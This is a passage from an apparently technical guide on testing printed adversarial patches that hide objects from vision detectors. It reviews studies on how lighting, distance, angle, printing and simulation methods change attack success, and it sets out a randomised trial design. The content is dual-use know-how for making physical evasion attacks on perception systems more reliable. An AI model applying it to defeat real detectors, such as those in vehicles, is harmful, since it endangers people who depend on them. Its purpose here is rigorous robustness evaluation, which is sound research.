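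A pattern reprinted with different inks may match the original's colors on a scanner but not under the test lamp, an effect called metamerism. A team that reprints a pattern this way should therefore also compare the two prints under that lamp.

Glossy paper also reflects some of the lamp's light straight off its surface. This glare adds roughly the same amount of light to dark and pale ink. If two areas have brightness values of 0.05 and 0.80, their contrast is 16:1, and adding 0.15 to each cuts it to less than 5:1. A shadow may cover only part of the pattern, leaving an edge that isn't in the file. Outdoors, the shaded part is also bluer, because most of its light comes from the sky, so no single white balance suits the whole print. At night, a real stop sign sends headlight beams back towards the driver and ordinary paper doesn't, so a paper sticker can look much darker against the sign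 than it does by day.

Digital tests usually imitate a change of light by multiplying pixel values. This works for raw sensor readings of matt ink when only the lamp's brightness changes. In a finished picture, the camera has already applied its tone curve, and with the common 1/2.2 curve, doubling the light multiplies the pixel value by only about 1.37. Two inks that have the same pixel value under one lamp may also differ under another, but multiplication keeps their values the same. *Image Segmentation via Divisive Normalization* (2024) met this problem when recolouring photographs to simulate coloured lamps. The method must guess a reflectance spectrum for every pixel, and the paper acknowledges that many different spectra would fit.

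### The Graz study

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) compared real and simulated changes in lighting. At Graz University of Technology, they set up a fixed indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They lit it with a colour-changing IKEA lamp and filmed it with a Microsoft webcam. They repeated the brightness and colour tests with an Ausdom webcam.

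They printed two patches on ordinary paper with a standard printer. The "global" patch, computed for the detector YOLOv3, is meant to suppress detections from anywhere in the scene. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), so a lower score means a stronger attack. The "local" patch, computed for YOLOv5, has to overlap the object it hides, and they scored it by the detector's confidence in that object.

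The brightness test kept the exposure fixed and varied the light from 4 to 61 lux. The global patch kept working as the scene got darker. When the scene got brighter and the image began to clip, the printed patch lost its effect, and mAP rose to the level of the scene without a patch. A digital copy of the patch worked equally well at every light level.

The cause was overexposure, since 61 lux is dim compared with a typical office, at 300 to 500 lux, or direct sunlight, which can exceed 50,000. The same patch might still work in a much brighter room if the camera adjusted its exposure. It is also unclear how overexposed the images were. The paper gives the exposure calibration level as 15 nits, but nits measure the light leaving a surface, whereas lux measures the light arriving. Matt white paper needs about 47 lux to give off 15 nits, so the brightest setting was only about 1.3 times too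 bright if the paper's unit is right. If the level was really 15 lux, which fits the heavy clipping better, the setting was four times too bright.

Schack and colleagues also found that their light meter's readings didn't match the brightness they calculated from the images. The readings rose about 15-fold, from 4 to 61, while the image values rose 3.6-fold, from 68 to 243. They attribute the mismatch to the camera's settings, uneven light and the position of the meter. A standard tone curve could explain most of the mismatch, because it would turn a 15-fold rise in light into a rise of about 3.5-fold in the image values. They rescaled the digital test to match the image values, which corrects the range but can't restore detail lost to clipping.

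The local patch mostly behaved in the opposite way. The table shows YOLOv5's average confidence in four of the objects with the patch and, for comparison, in normal light without it.

| Light | Person | Plant | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 lux | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 15 lux | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 35 lux | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 61 lux | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
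| Normal light, no patch | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

In brighter light, the patch appeared more effective on the person and the bottle but much less effective on the racket. Schack and colleagues suggest that the local patch clipped less because it had fewer bright spots, but say the differences need more testing. The brightness table has no readings without a patch at each light level. YOLOv5 may have missed the racket at 6 lux because it was too dark to see, and the person at 61 lux because the picture was washed out. The team used a random-noise patch as a control when it varied the size of the local patch, and the brightness test needs the same control.

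Coloured light produced the widest gap between the real scene and the simulation. Under a coloured lamp, YOLOv3 scored an mAP of 0.40 on the real scene. To simulate the lamp, the team trained a small neural network to choose adjustments to brightness, contrast, hue and saturation, then applied them to a picture of the scene in natural light. YOLOv3 scored 0.14 on the best simulation, so a tester who relied on the simulation would have thought the attack much stronger than it was.

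The network had only 28 pictures, including 23 for training and one for the final test. Its failure could mean that four adjustments can't reproduce a coloured lamp, as the team concludes, or that 23 pictures were too few for the network to learn the right values. Searching directly for the four values that best match the test picture would help distinguish these explanations. The comparison of 0.40 with 0.14 comes from only one example.

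The team also ran through the lamp's whole range of hues. The printed global patch failed between about 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel (blue to magenta). When the team shifted the hue in software instead, the patch weakened only slightly, between 150 and 200 degrees. The local patch did worst below 30 and above 300 degrees, where the hues are mostly red and pink. The lamp's hue values come from its phone app and don't fully describe the light. At 42 degrees, YOLOv5's confidence was 0.60 for the person and 0.35 for the bottle. At 43 degrees, it was 0.31 and zero. A one-degree change in hue is very unlikely to cause those drops, so the light's brightness or saturation had probably changed too.

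Rotation affected the digital and printed patches similarly, although the digital patch was stronger throughout. The global patch still worked when turned up to 40° away from the camera about either of two axes, but lost its effect when rotated more than 20° in the plane of the picture. The results probably agree because software can calculate the new outline of a flat sheet exactly, whereas it can only estimate how ink responds to a new lamp. But tilting a real sheet also changes its lighting. With the local patch on the cup, a 30° tilt one way raised the detector's confidence from zero to 0.43, while the same tilt the other way left it at zero. The outline is nearly the same in both cases, so the difference may come from uneven light, glare or a small shift in where the patch covered the cup.

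These results come from one indoor scene, one kind of print and two detectors that were already several years old. In a workshop version of the study, Schack and colleagues say they left out lighter models such as YOLOv3-tiny because the patch-generating software would have needed major changes. The study is good evidence that a simulation of lighting can be badly wrong, but the light levels and hues at which these two patches failed shouldn't be used as limits for any other patch.

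### Sun, shade and night

Outdoor results conflict on whether bright light helps or hurts an attack. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed patches on the roofs of real cars and filmed them from a tall building and from a drone. They measured the detector's objectness score, which is its confidence that a box contains any object, and divided the average score with a patch by the average without one. A lower ratio means a stronger attack.

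| Place and height, parked cars | Sun | Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Side street, about 40 m, first set | 0.251 | 0.255 |
| Side street, about 40 m, second set | 0.285 | 0.197 |
| Car park, about 60 m | 0.509 | 0.208 |

The patch worked about equally well in sun and shade in the first comparison and better in shade in the other two. Glare or clipping on the coated paper could explain the difference, but so could a change of viewpoint. Woo and Lee chose a ratio of averages because they couldn't get matched pairs of frames outdoors, where the light, the camera and the position of the car all shift between recordings. The ratio isolates the patch's effect only if the frames with and without the patch were recorded under the same conditions.

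Woo and Lee also tested whether simulating weather during optimisation makes a patch more robust. Software brightened or darkened each training image, added snow, rain or fog, gave it autumn colours, or left it alone. In digital tests, the roof patch lowered objectness by 72.6% when trained without weather and by 53.8% when trained with it. They conclude that simulated weather doesn't help, but their mAP figures suggest the opposite. The weather-trained patch left the detector with the lower mAP in all six comparisons, including 4.1% against 6.0% for the roof patch, so the conclusion depends on the measure. Neither result shows how the patches would perform in real fog or rain. *AdvScene* likewise notes that varying brightness in training doesn't replace testing the finished patch in a scene.

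Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 printed patches with an iPhone 16 Pro at five light levels, at 3, 6 and 9 m, and from many angles. The attacks weakened as the light increased and as the camera moved away. However, they number the light levels from 1 to 5 without giving lux readings, so another team can't recreate them. They also took only 540 frames, an average of 18 per patch, whereas covering every combination of light and distance from just two angles would take 30 per patch. Frames at different light levels may therefore also differ in distance or angle.

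A higher success rate at night can also come from the design of the attack. *SwitchPatch* (2025) reports more success at night than in strong daylight, but its patch only switches on when the attacker projects coloured light onto it. Daylight washes out the projection, so the result doesn't apply to ordinary prints.

### How many pattern elements fit in a pixel

Moving the camera changes how much of the pattern it can resolve. The September 2026 study of vehicle decals by Shrestha and colleagues gives a simple way to calculate this. If a square pattern has $R$ elements along a side of $s$ metres, each element is $s/R$ metres wide. If one image pixel covers $g$ metres of the surface, the number of elements that fit across it is

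$$\rho = \frac{g}{s/R} = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

Their decal has 256 elements along 2.0 m, and one pixel covers 0.056 m, so

$$\rho = \frac{256 \times 0.056}{2.0} = 7.17$$

Each pixel therefore averages about 51 elements, and the whole decal is only 36 pixels wide in the image.

For a camera pointing straight at the surface from $d$ metres, $g = d/f$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The simulated camera in this study has a focal length of about 711 pixels, so $g = 0.056$ m per pixel corresponds to a height of about 40 m. Doubling the distance doubles $\rho$. If software shrinks the image before the model receives it, the tester should calculate $g$ from the smaller image.

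An angled view lowers the resolution. Tilting the line of sight by an angle $\theta$ squashes the pattern by a factor of $\cos\theta$ in one direction. If the camera stays at the same height, its distance from the pattern also grows by a factor of $1/\cos\theta$. At 60°, each pixel then covers about twice as many elements across the pattern and four times as many along the squashed direction, so 7.17 elements per pixel becomes about 14 and 29.

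### Success by angle, altitude and time of day

Shrestha and colleagues rendered vehicles from many viewpoints and measured how often the decal fooled SegFormer-B0, one of the two models they had used to design it. To separate the effect of height from that of angle, they compared heights using only views from almost directly overhead. The middle columns below are calculated from the formula and ignore the vehicle's height.

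| Altitude | Elements per pixel | Width of decal in pixels | Attack success rate | Eligible views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 3.4–5.4 | 75–47 | 69.1% | 68 |
| 30–40 m | 5.4–7.2 | 47–36 | 18.2% | 55 |
| 40–50 m | 7.2–9.0 | 36–28 | 6.7% | 60 |
| 50–63 m | 9.0–11.3 | 28–23 | 3.6% | 55 |

Shrestha and colleagues link the fall to the loss of fine detail, but that probably explains only part of it. Their optimiser had already smoothed away most of the detail that the camera couldn't resolve from about 40 m, so moving closer than that should reveal little extra detail. The vehicle also takes up more of the picture at low altitude, which may change how the model processes it.

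The success rate also fell steadily as the camera's angle from vertical increased, from 28.9% within 10° to 17.2% between 20° and 30° and 4.0% between 40° and 50°. None of the 80 eligible views beyond 60° succeeded. An unoptimised decal of the same size had almost no effect at any angle or altitude. The optimised decal's success rates don't isolate the effect of angle, because the researchers had optimised it only for views within 8° of vertical and their camera moved farther from the vehicle as the angle increased.

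Time of day made less difference than distance and angle over the ranges tested. The decal succeeded in 17.4% of 367 eligible views in the morning, 11.8% of 1,036 at midday and 10.8% of 397 in the evening. But the lighting range was less demanding, because the viewpoints extended to where the decal stopped working, while the lighting covered only three times of day in clear weather, with no night, cloud or coloured lamps.

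Even the 6.6-percentage-point difference in success rate between morning and evening might not come from the light. Moving a tenth of the overhead views from the highest altitude group to the lowest would raise the overall success rate for overhead views by about 6.5 points. The three lighting groups differ in size and may also differ in their mix of viewpoints, so a fair comparison would match altitude and angle before comparing the light.

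How well printed patches on people work also depends on distance and angle, but at much shorter range. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, patches 24 cm wide worked best from 1 to 1.5 m and from straight ahead, and less well from 30° to either side.

Moving or turning the pattern to test another distance or angle also changes the lighting, unless the lamp moves with the pattern. Moving the pattern from 1 m to 2 m away from a small lamp cuts the light on it to about a quarter. Turning it 60° away from the lamp halves the light, and a much smaller turn can bring glare into the camera's view or take it out.

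### Measuring the light during a trial

This routine needs a lux meter, a tape measure, an angle gauge, a grey card and a colour chart. A spectrometer helps if the lamp has an unusual spectrum. The pattern has to be printed, because the lamp hardly affects the look of a pattern shown on a screen, such as the one in the laboratory protocol of *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*.

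1. Fix the camera, the object and the pattern, and mark their positions on the floor. Measure the distances from the pattern to the lens and to the lamp, and the angles at which the camera and the lamp face it.
2. Count how many pixels wide the pattern is at the model's input, and calculate $\rho$. This also checks the tape measure. When Shrestha and colleagues photographed printed decals on model vehicles, somebody had put their frame of position markers together wrongly. They recovered the distance from the known length of the vehicle and its length in pixels.
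3. Let indoor lamps warm up for at least 15 minutes. Many lamps flicker 100 or 120 times a second, so choose an exposure time that covers whole cycles.
4. Hold the lux meter flat against the pattern, facing outwards, and take readings at the centre and at all four corners. A reading elsewhere in the room doesn't show how much light reaches the print. Report the lowest and highest values as well as the average.
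5. Record the make, model and settings of the lamp, and its spectrum if possible. Photograph the grey card, the colour chart and some printed squares of the pattern's own colours, since the chart's inks may respond differently to the lamp.
6. Check the captured images for clipping, in the raw files if the camera saves them. Report the share of the pattern's pixels that have reached the maximum in any channel. To check for glare, compare the darkest ink at the centre and at each corner.
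7. At every light level, film the pattern, the unoptimised control and the bare object from the same position. If the detector misses the bare object, that level can't show whether the attack works.
8. Indoors, repeat the meter reading at the start and end of each block of trials and after any change to the set-up. Outdoors, take one immediately before and after every recording, or leave a logging meter running beside the pattern. Decide beforehand how much drift to accept, for example 10%, and flag the recordings that exceed it.

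Shrestha and colleagues' method of photographing model vehicles is worth copying for outdoor tests. They took each pair of pictures, one with the decal and one without, from the same position and seconds apart, so that both had nearly the same light and automatic exposure.

It's best to vary the light first at one distance and angle where the attack works well. If the attack already fails half the time because the pattern is too small in the picture, the effect of a new lamp is harder to see. The tester can then repeat the brightest and dimmest levels at the farthest distance and steepest angle that the claim covers, in case a pattern that tolerates each change on its own fails when they occur together. Testing each brightness level with both fixed and automatic exposure shows whether a failure comes from clipping, which automatic exposure might prevent in normal use.

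## Using simulation in place of physical tests

Testing ten patches at five distances, five angles and four light levels takes 1,000 set-ups, not counting the bare object and the control. Outdoors, the sun moves and clouds pass between set-ups, so the tester can't repeat one exactly. A controlled indoor rig makes trials repeatable, but not much quicker. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero built one, with a camera rail and two household bulbs, to keep out passing objects and changes of light.

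*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) points out that most physical studies rely on a few examples, and that differences in angle, light and sometimes printer make their results hard to compare. Testers therefore often replace part of the print-and-capture chain with software or a screen. The four substitutes below are ordered roughly from least to most realistic.

### Pasting the patch into photographs

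The simplest substitute for a physical test needs only photographs with labelled objects. Software shrinks the patch to a fixed fraction of each object, randomly changes its rotation, size, brightness and noise, and pastes it in. The attacker usually used the same random changes in expectation over transformation (EOT), so the test may only confirm that the patch works under the conditions it was made for.

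Zheng and colleagues pasted each of 94 patches into 1,000 photographs, mostly by attaching it to every labelled person. This gave 94,000 test images, compared with 540 in their physical check. Pasting also isolates the effect of the patch, because the photographs with and without it are otherwise identical. But a pasted patch is not printed, lit or photographed with the scene, so it can appear bright on a person standing in shade, or sharp in a blurred picture.

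Zheng and colleagues compared defences that find a patch and blank it out. When patches were pasted in digitally, the average precision of a defence called PAD was within half a point of the best of nine. In photographs of printed patches, many of the others beat PAD because it tended to misidentify people as patches and erase them too. Zheng and colleagues still conclude that defences that do well digitally generally do well physically.

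Woo and Lee found a reversal between placing a patch as a sheet on the car's roof and placing it as strips, 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, around the car. The table shows how far each placement lowered the detector's objectness score. The figures for printed patches come from two sets of recordings of parked cars in the sun.

| Placement | Pasted | Printed, first set | Printed, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
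| On the roof | 72.6% | 74.9% | 71.5% |
| Around the car | 85.5% | 57.1% | 25.2% |

The roof patch kept its effect, while the strips lost a third of theirs in one set and more than two thirds in the other. Woo and Lee attribute the difference to the roof patch being more consistently visible. Blur from 40 m up probably also weakens narrow strips more. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the digital figure averages the fall for each detected car and the printed figure compares averages over separate frames. By mean average precision (mAP), the roof patch was already slightly more effective in the digital test, at 6.0% against 7.5%, so a tester using mAP would not have seen the ranking reverse.

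The same test shows why pasting needs a control. The detector's mAP was 56.2% without a patch and 20.0% with a random pattern pasted on the roof. Covering the roof alone therefore accounts for almost three quarters of the optimised patch's effect on mAP, although Woo and Lee attribute that effect mainly to the optimised pattern.

### Fitting the patch to each photograph

REAP replaces random changes to a patch with measured ones. For each of 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs, it stores the changes in shape and brightness that a patch on that sign would need.

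Software finds the sign's shape by tracing its outline and fitting a polygon or an ellipse to it. It then picks four reference points, such as corners, which are enough to calculate the sign's slant in perspective. Triangular signs have only three corners, so the software can stretch and slant the patch but can't make its far side smaller. Hingun and colleagues checked all the signs by eye and corrected the mistakes.

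For the light, they change every pixel value $P$ in the patch to

$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$$

where $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign and $\alpha$ is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. Suppose that these percentiles are 0.55 and 0.15 for a sign in shade, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then $\alpha$ is 0.40 and $\beta$ is 0.15, so black in the file becomes 0.15 and white becomes 0.55. The patch keeps only 40% of its contrast, whereas a simply pasted patch would keep all of it.

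This step applies the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to red, green and blue, so it can dim a patch but can't imitate a coloured lamp. The more elaborate colour matching in the Graz study failed under such a lamp. The step also omits glare, shadow edges and all printing errors, and the patch doesn't pass through the camera's lens or image processor.

Hingun and colleagues checked the realism of their method on 44 pairs of photographs, each showing a real sign with and without a physical patch. The drawn patch's pixel values were typically off by about 11% of the full range. Perspective fitting placed the corners about a third more accurately than shifting and scaling alone. These comparisons measure how closely the drawn patch looks like the real one, but a detector may still react to the two differently.

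### Why the simpler simulation misled

Hingun and colleagues compared their benchmark with a synthetic test of the kind common in earlier papers. For the synthetic test, they put the patch on a clean drawing of a sign, rotated the sign by up to 15° and pasted it at a random place in a street photograph. The table shows average attack success rates for a patch 10 inches square. The hardened detectors were also trained on images containing adversarial patches. REAP-S is a version of the benchmark that groups the signs into 11 types by shape and size.

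| Detector | Synthetic test | REAP-S |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, hardened | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF, hardened | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO, hardened | 22.6% | 0.1% |

The synthetic test gave a higher attack success rate than REAP-S every time. It also hid most of the benefit of hardening YOLOF. Attacks on the hardened YOLOF succeeded about as often as attacks on an ordinary Faster R-CNN in the synthetic test, but only about a third as often on REAP-S. Unusually difficult photographs don't seem to explain the gap, because each detector missed almost the same share of unaltered signs in both tests.

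The two columns differ in their patches as well as their test images, because each patch was optimised on the kind of image used to test it. For the hardened detectors, however, Hingun and colleagues also applied patches made on the synthetic signs to the real ones. Success rates were 2.7%, 12.2% and 0.4%, so the patches lost most of their effect when only the test changed. Lighting accounted for a large part of the difference. Removing the lighting step raised attack success by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN, while changing the geometric step had much less effect.

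Hingun and colleagues conclude that success in the synthetic test doesn't predict success on their benchmark, because for a given detector, the types of sign that were easiest to attack often differed between the two tests. But ranking all 18 combinations of six detectors and three patch sizes by average success gives nearly the same order in both tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match). A simple simulation may therefore be good enough to show that a larger patch works better, but not to identify which signs are most at risk.

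REAP also suggests that patches are less of a threat than researchers had believed. On the full benchmark, the small patch raised the share of missed signs by only 11 to 18 percentage points on ordinary detectors. But the largest patch, two 10 × 20 inch rectangles, succeeded on 82% to 86% of eligible signs in REAP-S. The paper describes the 2018 stop-sign sticker as close to that size, so its results don't contradict the sticker's success.

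REAP is a digital test. *AdvScene* lists it among benchmarks of real captures, but only the signs are real, and software draws the patches on them. The comparison therefore shows that a crude simulation gives different results from a better one. Neither column measures how often printed patches would have worked on the same signs.

### Moving a camera through a reconstructed scene

Each photograph in REAP is taken from one viewpoint, so a tester can't use it to follow a sign as the camera approaches it. *AdvScene*, a 2026 preprint by Yuan and Zhang at Clemson University, reconstructs a real place in three dimensions and moves a virtual camera through it.

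The reconstruction uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until renderings of the scene match photographs taken from many positions. Yuan and Zhang then choose one view and compute a patch for it with an ordinary attack. They add the patch to the scene by recolouring the blobs that already form the object's surface and adding new ones for fine detail. A penalty keeps the new blobs close to a flat plane fitted to the surface. Without it, the patch could look right from the chosen view but float in front of the object from any other. Other penalties keep the rest of the scene unchanged.

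The software renders 2,457 views of each scene, far more than anyone would photograph, by moving the camera while the scene, the patch and the original lighting stay fixed. It doesn't model printing errors, how ink reflects light, changes in the weather or a particular camera's processing.

Unlike REAP, *AdvScene* includes a physical check of attack success. Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs and a laptop, and photographed them from many positions. They estimated the camera's position for each photograph, rendered the scene from there and ran an image classifier on both images. They also tried a version of pasting, in which software slanted the flat patch to match each view and laid it over a clean render. The table gives attack success rates.

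| Distance | Angle | Printed | Pasted | Reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
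| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The third row is the strongest evidence for reconstruction. When viewed from close up and far to one side, the printed patch almost never worked, but pasting predicted a 60% success rate. Beyond 3 m, reconstruction overestimated the success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, and pasting was more accurate. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the scene or camera position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels.

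The reported overall consistency of 99.30% is 100% minus the gap between the two overall success rates. This overstates the simulation's accuracy because overestimates in one row cancel underestimates in another. The average gap per row is about 6 percentage points for the reconstruction and 19 for pasting. The measure also doesn't show whether the attack succeeded in the same pictures. With overall rates of 45.3% and 46.0%, photographs and their renders could agree in anywhere from 9% to 99% of pairs, and two unrelated sets of results would agree in about half. Since every photograph has a matching render, reporting the share of pairs that agree would show how often the simulation reproduces the physical result.

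After this check, Yuan and Zhang concentrate on near and medium distances. But their driving tests place patches on roadside signs to hide them from detectors, and a car's camera normally sees such signs from much farther than 3 m. The physical check also used a classifier rather than a detector, with attacks that aimed for a chosen label. The driving results are therefore predictions that have not been tested with printed patches.

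A simulation also can't measure the benefit of a technique that addresses an effect the simulation leaves out. *AdvScene* reports that changing the weight of the non-printability score barely affects where a patch works. But in a render, unprintable colours look exactly as they do in the file, so penalising them can't help.

### Showing the patch on a screen

Displaying the patch on a screen replaces only the print. The lens, sensor and camera processing are still real, and the tester can change the patch in seconds without moving anything.

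*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) uses this method to compare patches built from superpixels, small areas of uniform colour meant to survive changes in distance. The researchers put a flat screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities and filmed them in a laboratory with controlled light, from 2 to 9 m away and at angles of up to 45° to either side. The cut-outs keep pose and clothing constant, which a living person can't do. A blank screen and a random pattern served as controls.

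At most distances and angles, the superpixel patches lowered the detector's score more than AdvPatch, the 2019 patch from the six-camera test, did. The results also had unexplained spikes. The superpixel patches had worked against several other detectors when pasted into images. The researchers tested the patches physically on those detectors too, but say the results were not good enough to report. Without those results, readers cannot tell how much the pasted-image tests overstated transfer to other detectors.

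In earlier work, Hoory and colleagues mounted screens on the side and back of a car and changed the displayed patch as conditions changed. According to the survey by Guesmi and colleagues, the detector YOLOv2 missed the car in about 90% of frames. The attack itself used screens, so this figure doesn't need to be adjusted for printing.

A patch shown on a screen can differ in brightness from a printed one because a screen produces its own light, while paper reflects the light around it. A typical monitor emits about 300 nits when it shows white. Matt white paper reflects about 160 nits in an office lit at 500 lux and about 16,000 in direct sun at 50,000 lux. The patch would be about twice as bright on the screen as on paper in the office, but far too dim to match paper in direct sun.

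The superpixel study dropped the non-printability score because a screen isn't limited to a printer's gamut. Its patches may therefore contain colours that would print badly, and the study doesn't compare a patch on the screen with a print of the same patch.

Finally, the screen's pixel grid can interfere with the camera's. If the screen's pixels are $a$ apart and each camera pixel covers a width $b$ of the screen, with $a$ and $b$ nearly equal, false stripes appear at a spacing of

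$$\frac{ab}{\lvert a-b \rvert}$$

With $a$ = 0.50 mm and $b$ = 0.52 mm, the stripes are 13 mm apart, which is far enough to alter a patch. Moving the camera slightly changes their spacing, so a tester can recognise them quickly. The tester should look for them on a plain grey screen at every distance.

### Checking a substitute against prints

To validate a substitute, the tester prints some of the patches and runs them through both the substitute and a physical trial. The printed set should include patches that score as strong, middling and weak in the substitute. If the tester prints only the high-scoring patches, the trial can reveal false successes but not false failures, which are patches that score poorly in the substitute but work when printed. False failures do occur. The camera-agnostic patch hid people in 54% of digital tests and 96% of photographs.

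The simulated and physical trials should use the same model, threshold and measure of success. They also need to cover the extremes of distance, angle and light in the claim, because a simulation may be accurate at 1 m and wrong at 5 m. Both should include the bare object and an unoptimised control. If the simulation gives the wrong detection rate for the bare object, its errors have little to do with the patch.

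The tester then checks the order of the patches and their actual success rates. In this invented example, a team has printed five patches and tried two simulators:

| Patch | Printed | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 92% | 10% |
| B | 35% | 81% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 74% | 33% |
| D | 12% | 60% | 40% |
| E | 8% | 45% | 30% |
| Average | 26.6% | 70.4% | 26.6% |

A common measure of agreement in order is Spearman's rank correlation:

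$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patches and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of patch $i$. Simulator 1 ranks all five patches correctly, so every $d_i$ is zero and $r_s$ is 1. This makes the simulator a good guide to which patch to print first. But its rates are 37 to 48 percentage points too high. Anyone who quoted them would claim that patch D usually hides the object, when the printed patch does so about one time in eight.

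Simulator 2 has exactly the right average, so it would score 100% on *AdvScene*'s measure of consistency. But it ranks the patches in nearly the reverse of the correct order ($r_s$ = −0.7), and a team using that ranking would print patch D first.

Subtracting 44 points from Simulator 1's results would bring each within seven points of the printed rate. But that correction comes from the same five patches, so the team should test it on new ones before relying on it, and start again if the printer, lamp or camera changes. A correct ranking is also stronger evidence when it covers more patches, because random ordering would rank five correctly once in 120 attempts, but three once in six.

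The physical sample also has to be large enough to expose an error in the simulation. The decal designed by Shrestha and colleagues fooled the model in 12.1% of simulated views from nearly overhead. Their physical trial showed only that the true rate was probably no higher than 13.3%. That limit is consistent with the simulated rate but also with much lower rates, and Shrestha and colleagues say that the sample is too small to reveal a gap.

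### What each substitute can support

| Substitute | Claim it can support | What still needs a print |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting | The file fools this model under the stated digital changes | Any claim about a physical object |
| Fitting to photographs | A patch works better on some detectors or at some sizes, averaged over many drawn scenes | Success rates on real signs |
| Reconstructed scene | A patch fails from certain positions around one object, within the range checked against prints | Other distances, lights and materials |
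| Screen | One patch beats another through this camera in this room | The effects of ink, paper and changing light |

A retest of a printed attack shouldn't rely on simulation alone, whether the result supports or contradicts the original. If the original team reported 85% success with a print and a simulator gives 20%, the simulator may be wrong. Simulation is more useful for choosing which physical trials to run when their number is limited, such as those at the distances where success seems to fall fastest.

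## Planning the trial and analysing the counts

Suppose a team has the file for the stop-sign sticker and wants to know how much its effect depends on the printer, the camera and the light. With three of each, there are 27 combinations, or cells. A trial that covers every cell is a full factorial design.

The team prints four copies of the sticker on each printer, and four of a control, an unoptimised pattern of the same size on the same paper. With only one copy per printer, the team couldn't tell whether two printers differ by more than two prints from the same machine. At each of five marked distances, the team photographs the sign bare, with the control and with the sticker, from the same position and within seconds. These three photographs form a triplet. Four prints at five distances give 20 triplets per cell, so the 27 cells take 540 triplets, or 1,620 photographs. A triplet is eligible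 only if the detector finds the sign in the bare photograph.

### Subtracting the control

A sticker can hide a sign simply by covering part of it. Net success removes that share:

$$\text{net success} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{attack}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{control}}$$

The correction can be large. In the September 2026 study of vehicle decals by Shrestha and colleagues, the optimised decal hid vehicles from the detector FCOS in 5.3% of eligible simulated views and the control did so in 4.9%, a net success of 0.4 percentage points. They conclude that between half and nine tenths of the raw success on detectors came from the presence of an object of that size. Their figures support this for three of the four detectors, but for Faster R-CNN the control accounts for only a third or slightly more of the raw success (1.1% against 2.9% or 3.2%, depending on the decal).

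The choice of control also affects the net success rate. On the segmentation model SegFormer-B0, the optimised decal succeeded in 12.7% of eligible views, the unoptimised decal in 0.1%, and a plain grey square of the same size in 8.2%. Net success is therefore 12.6 points against the unoptimised decal but only 4.5 against the grey square. Pavlitskaya and colleagues found no significant difference when they replaced their white control patch with other colours, but they did not place their patches directly on the objects. Photographing two controls, one plain and one with a printed design, is safer. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, likewise argue that an adversarial patch should beat print-outs of other objects or textures.

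Subtracting the control's success rate from the sticker's can understate the sticker's effect. Suppose the detector finds the bare sign in 100 triplets. The control hides the sign in 40 of them, and the sticker hides it in the same 40 and in 50 others. Net success is 50%, although the sticker worked in 50 of the 60 triplets where the detector still found the sign with the control on it. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era*, therefore count success only on images where the model still finds the person behind a grey patch. Their measure, conditional ASR, would be 83% here. They add that a grey patch may affect the most precise models most, because a tight box loses more of its overlap when the middle of the object is covered.

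Conditional ASR suits their tests, which are digital, better than it suits photographs. A model's output is the same each time for the same file, but two photographs of one scene differ. If a detector misses 10% of photographs at random, a second photograph of the control would score a conditional ASR of 10% and a net success of zero. Net success is therefore the better main figure for a physical trial. A team that also wants the conditional rate should photograph the control twice and report how often the second photograph fails when the first doesn't.

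### The order of the photographs

If the team photographed all the prints from one printer on Monday and all those from another on Tuesday, any change in the room overnight would look like a difference between printers. A random order prevents this, but a completely random one would mean changing the lamp between most triplets and waiting for it to warm up each time. The usual compromise, a split-plot design, randomises in layers:

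1. Divide the trial into 12 sessions, four for each lamp, and draw their order at random.
2. Assign one print from each printer to each session at random, so that every print appears once under every lamp.
3. Within a session, shuffle the cameras, and for each camera shuffle the prints and distances.
4. Within each triplet, shuffle the bare sign, the control and the sticker.

A session then contains 45 triplets. The team should draw up the whole list before the first session and keep a record of any photographs it had to retake.

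Because the lamp changes only between sessions, the sample size for comparing two lamps is four sessions per lamp, even though each lamp has 180 triplets. With one session per lamp, the team couldn't separate the effect of the lamp from the effect of the day.

### Dividing up the variation

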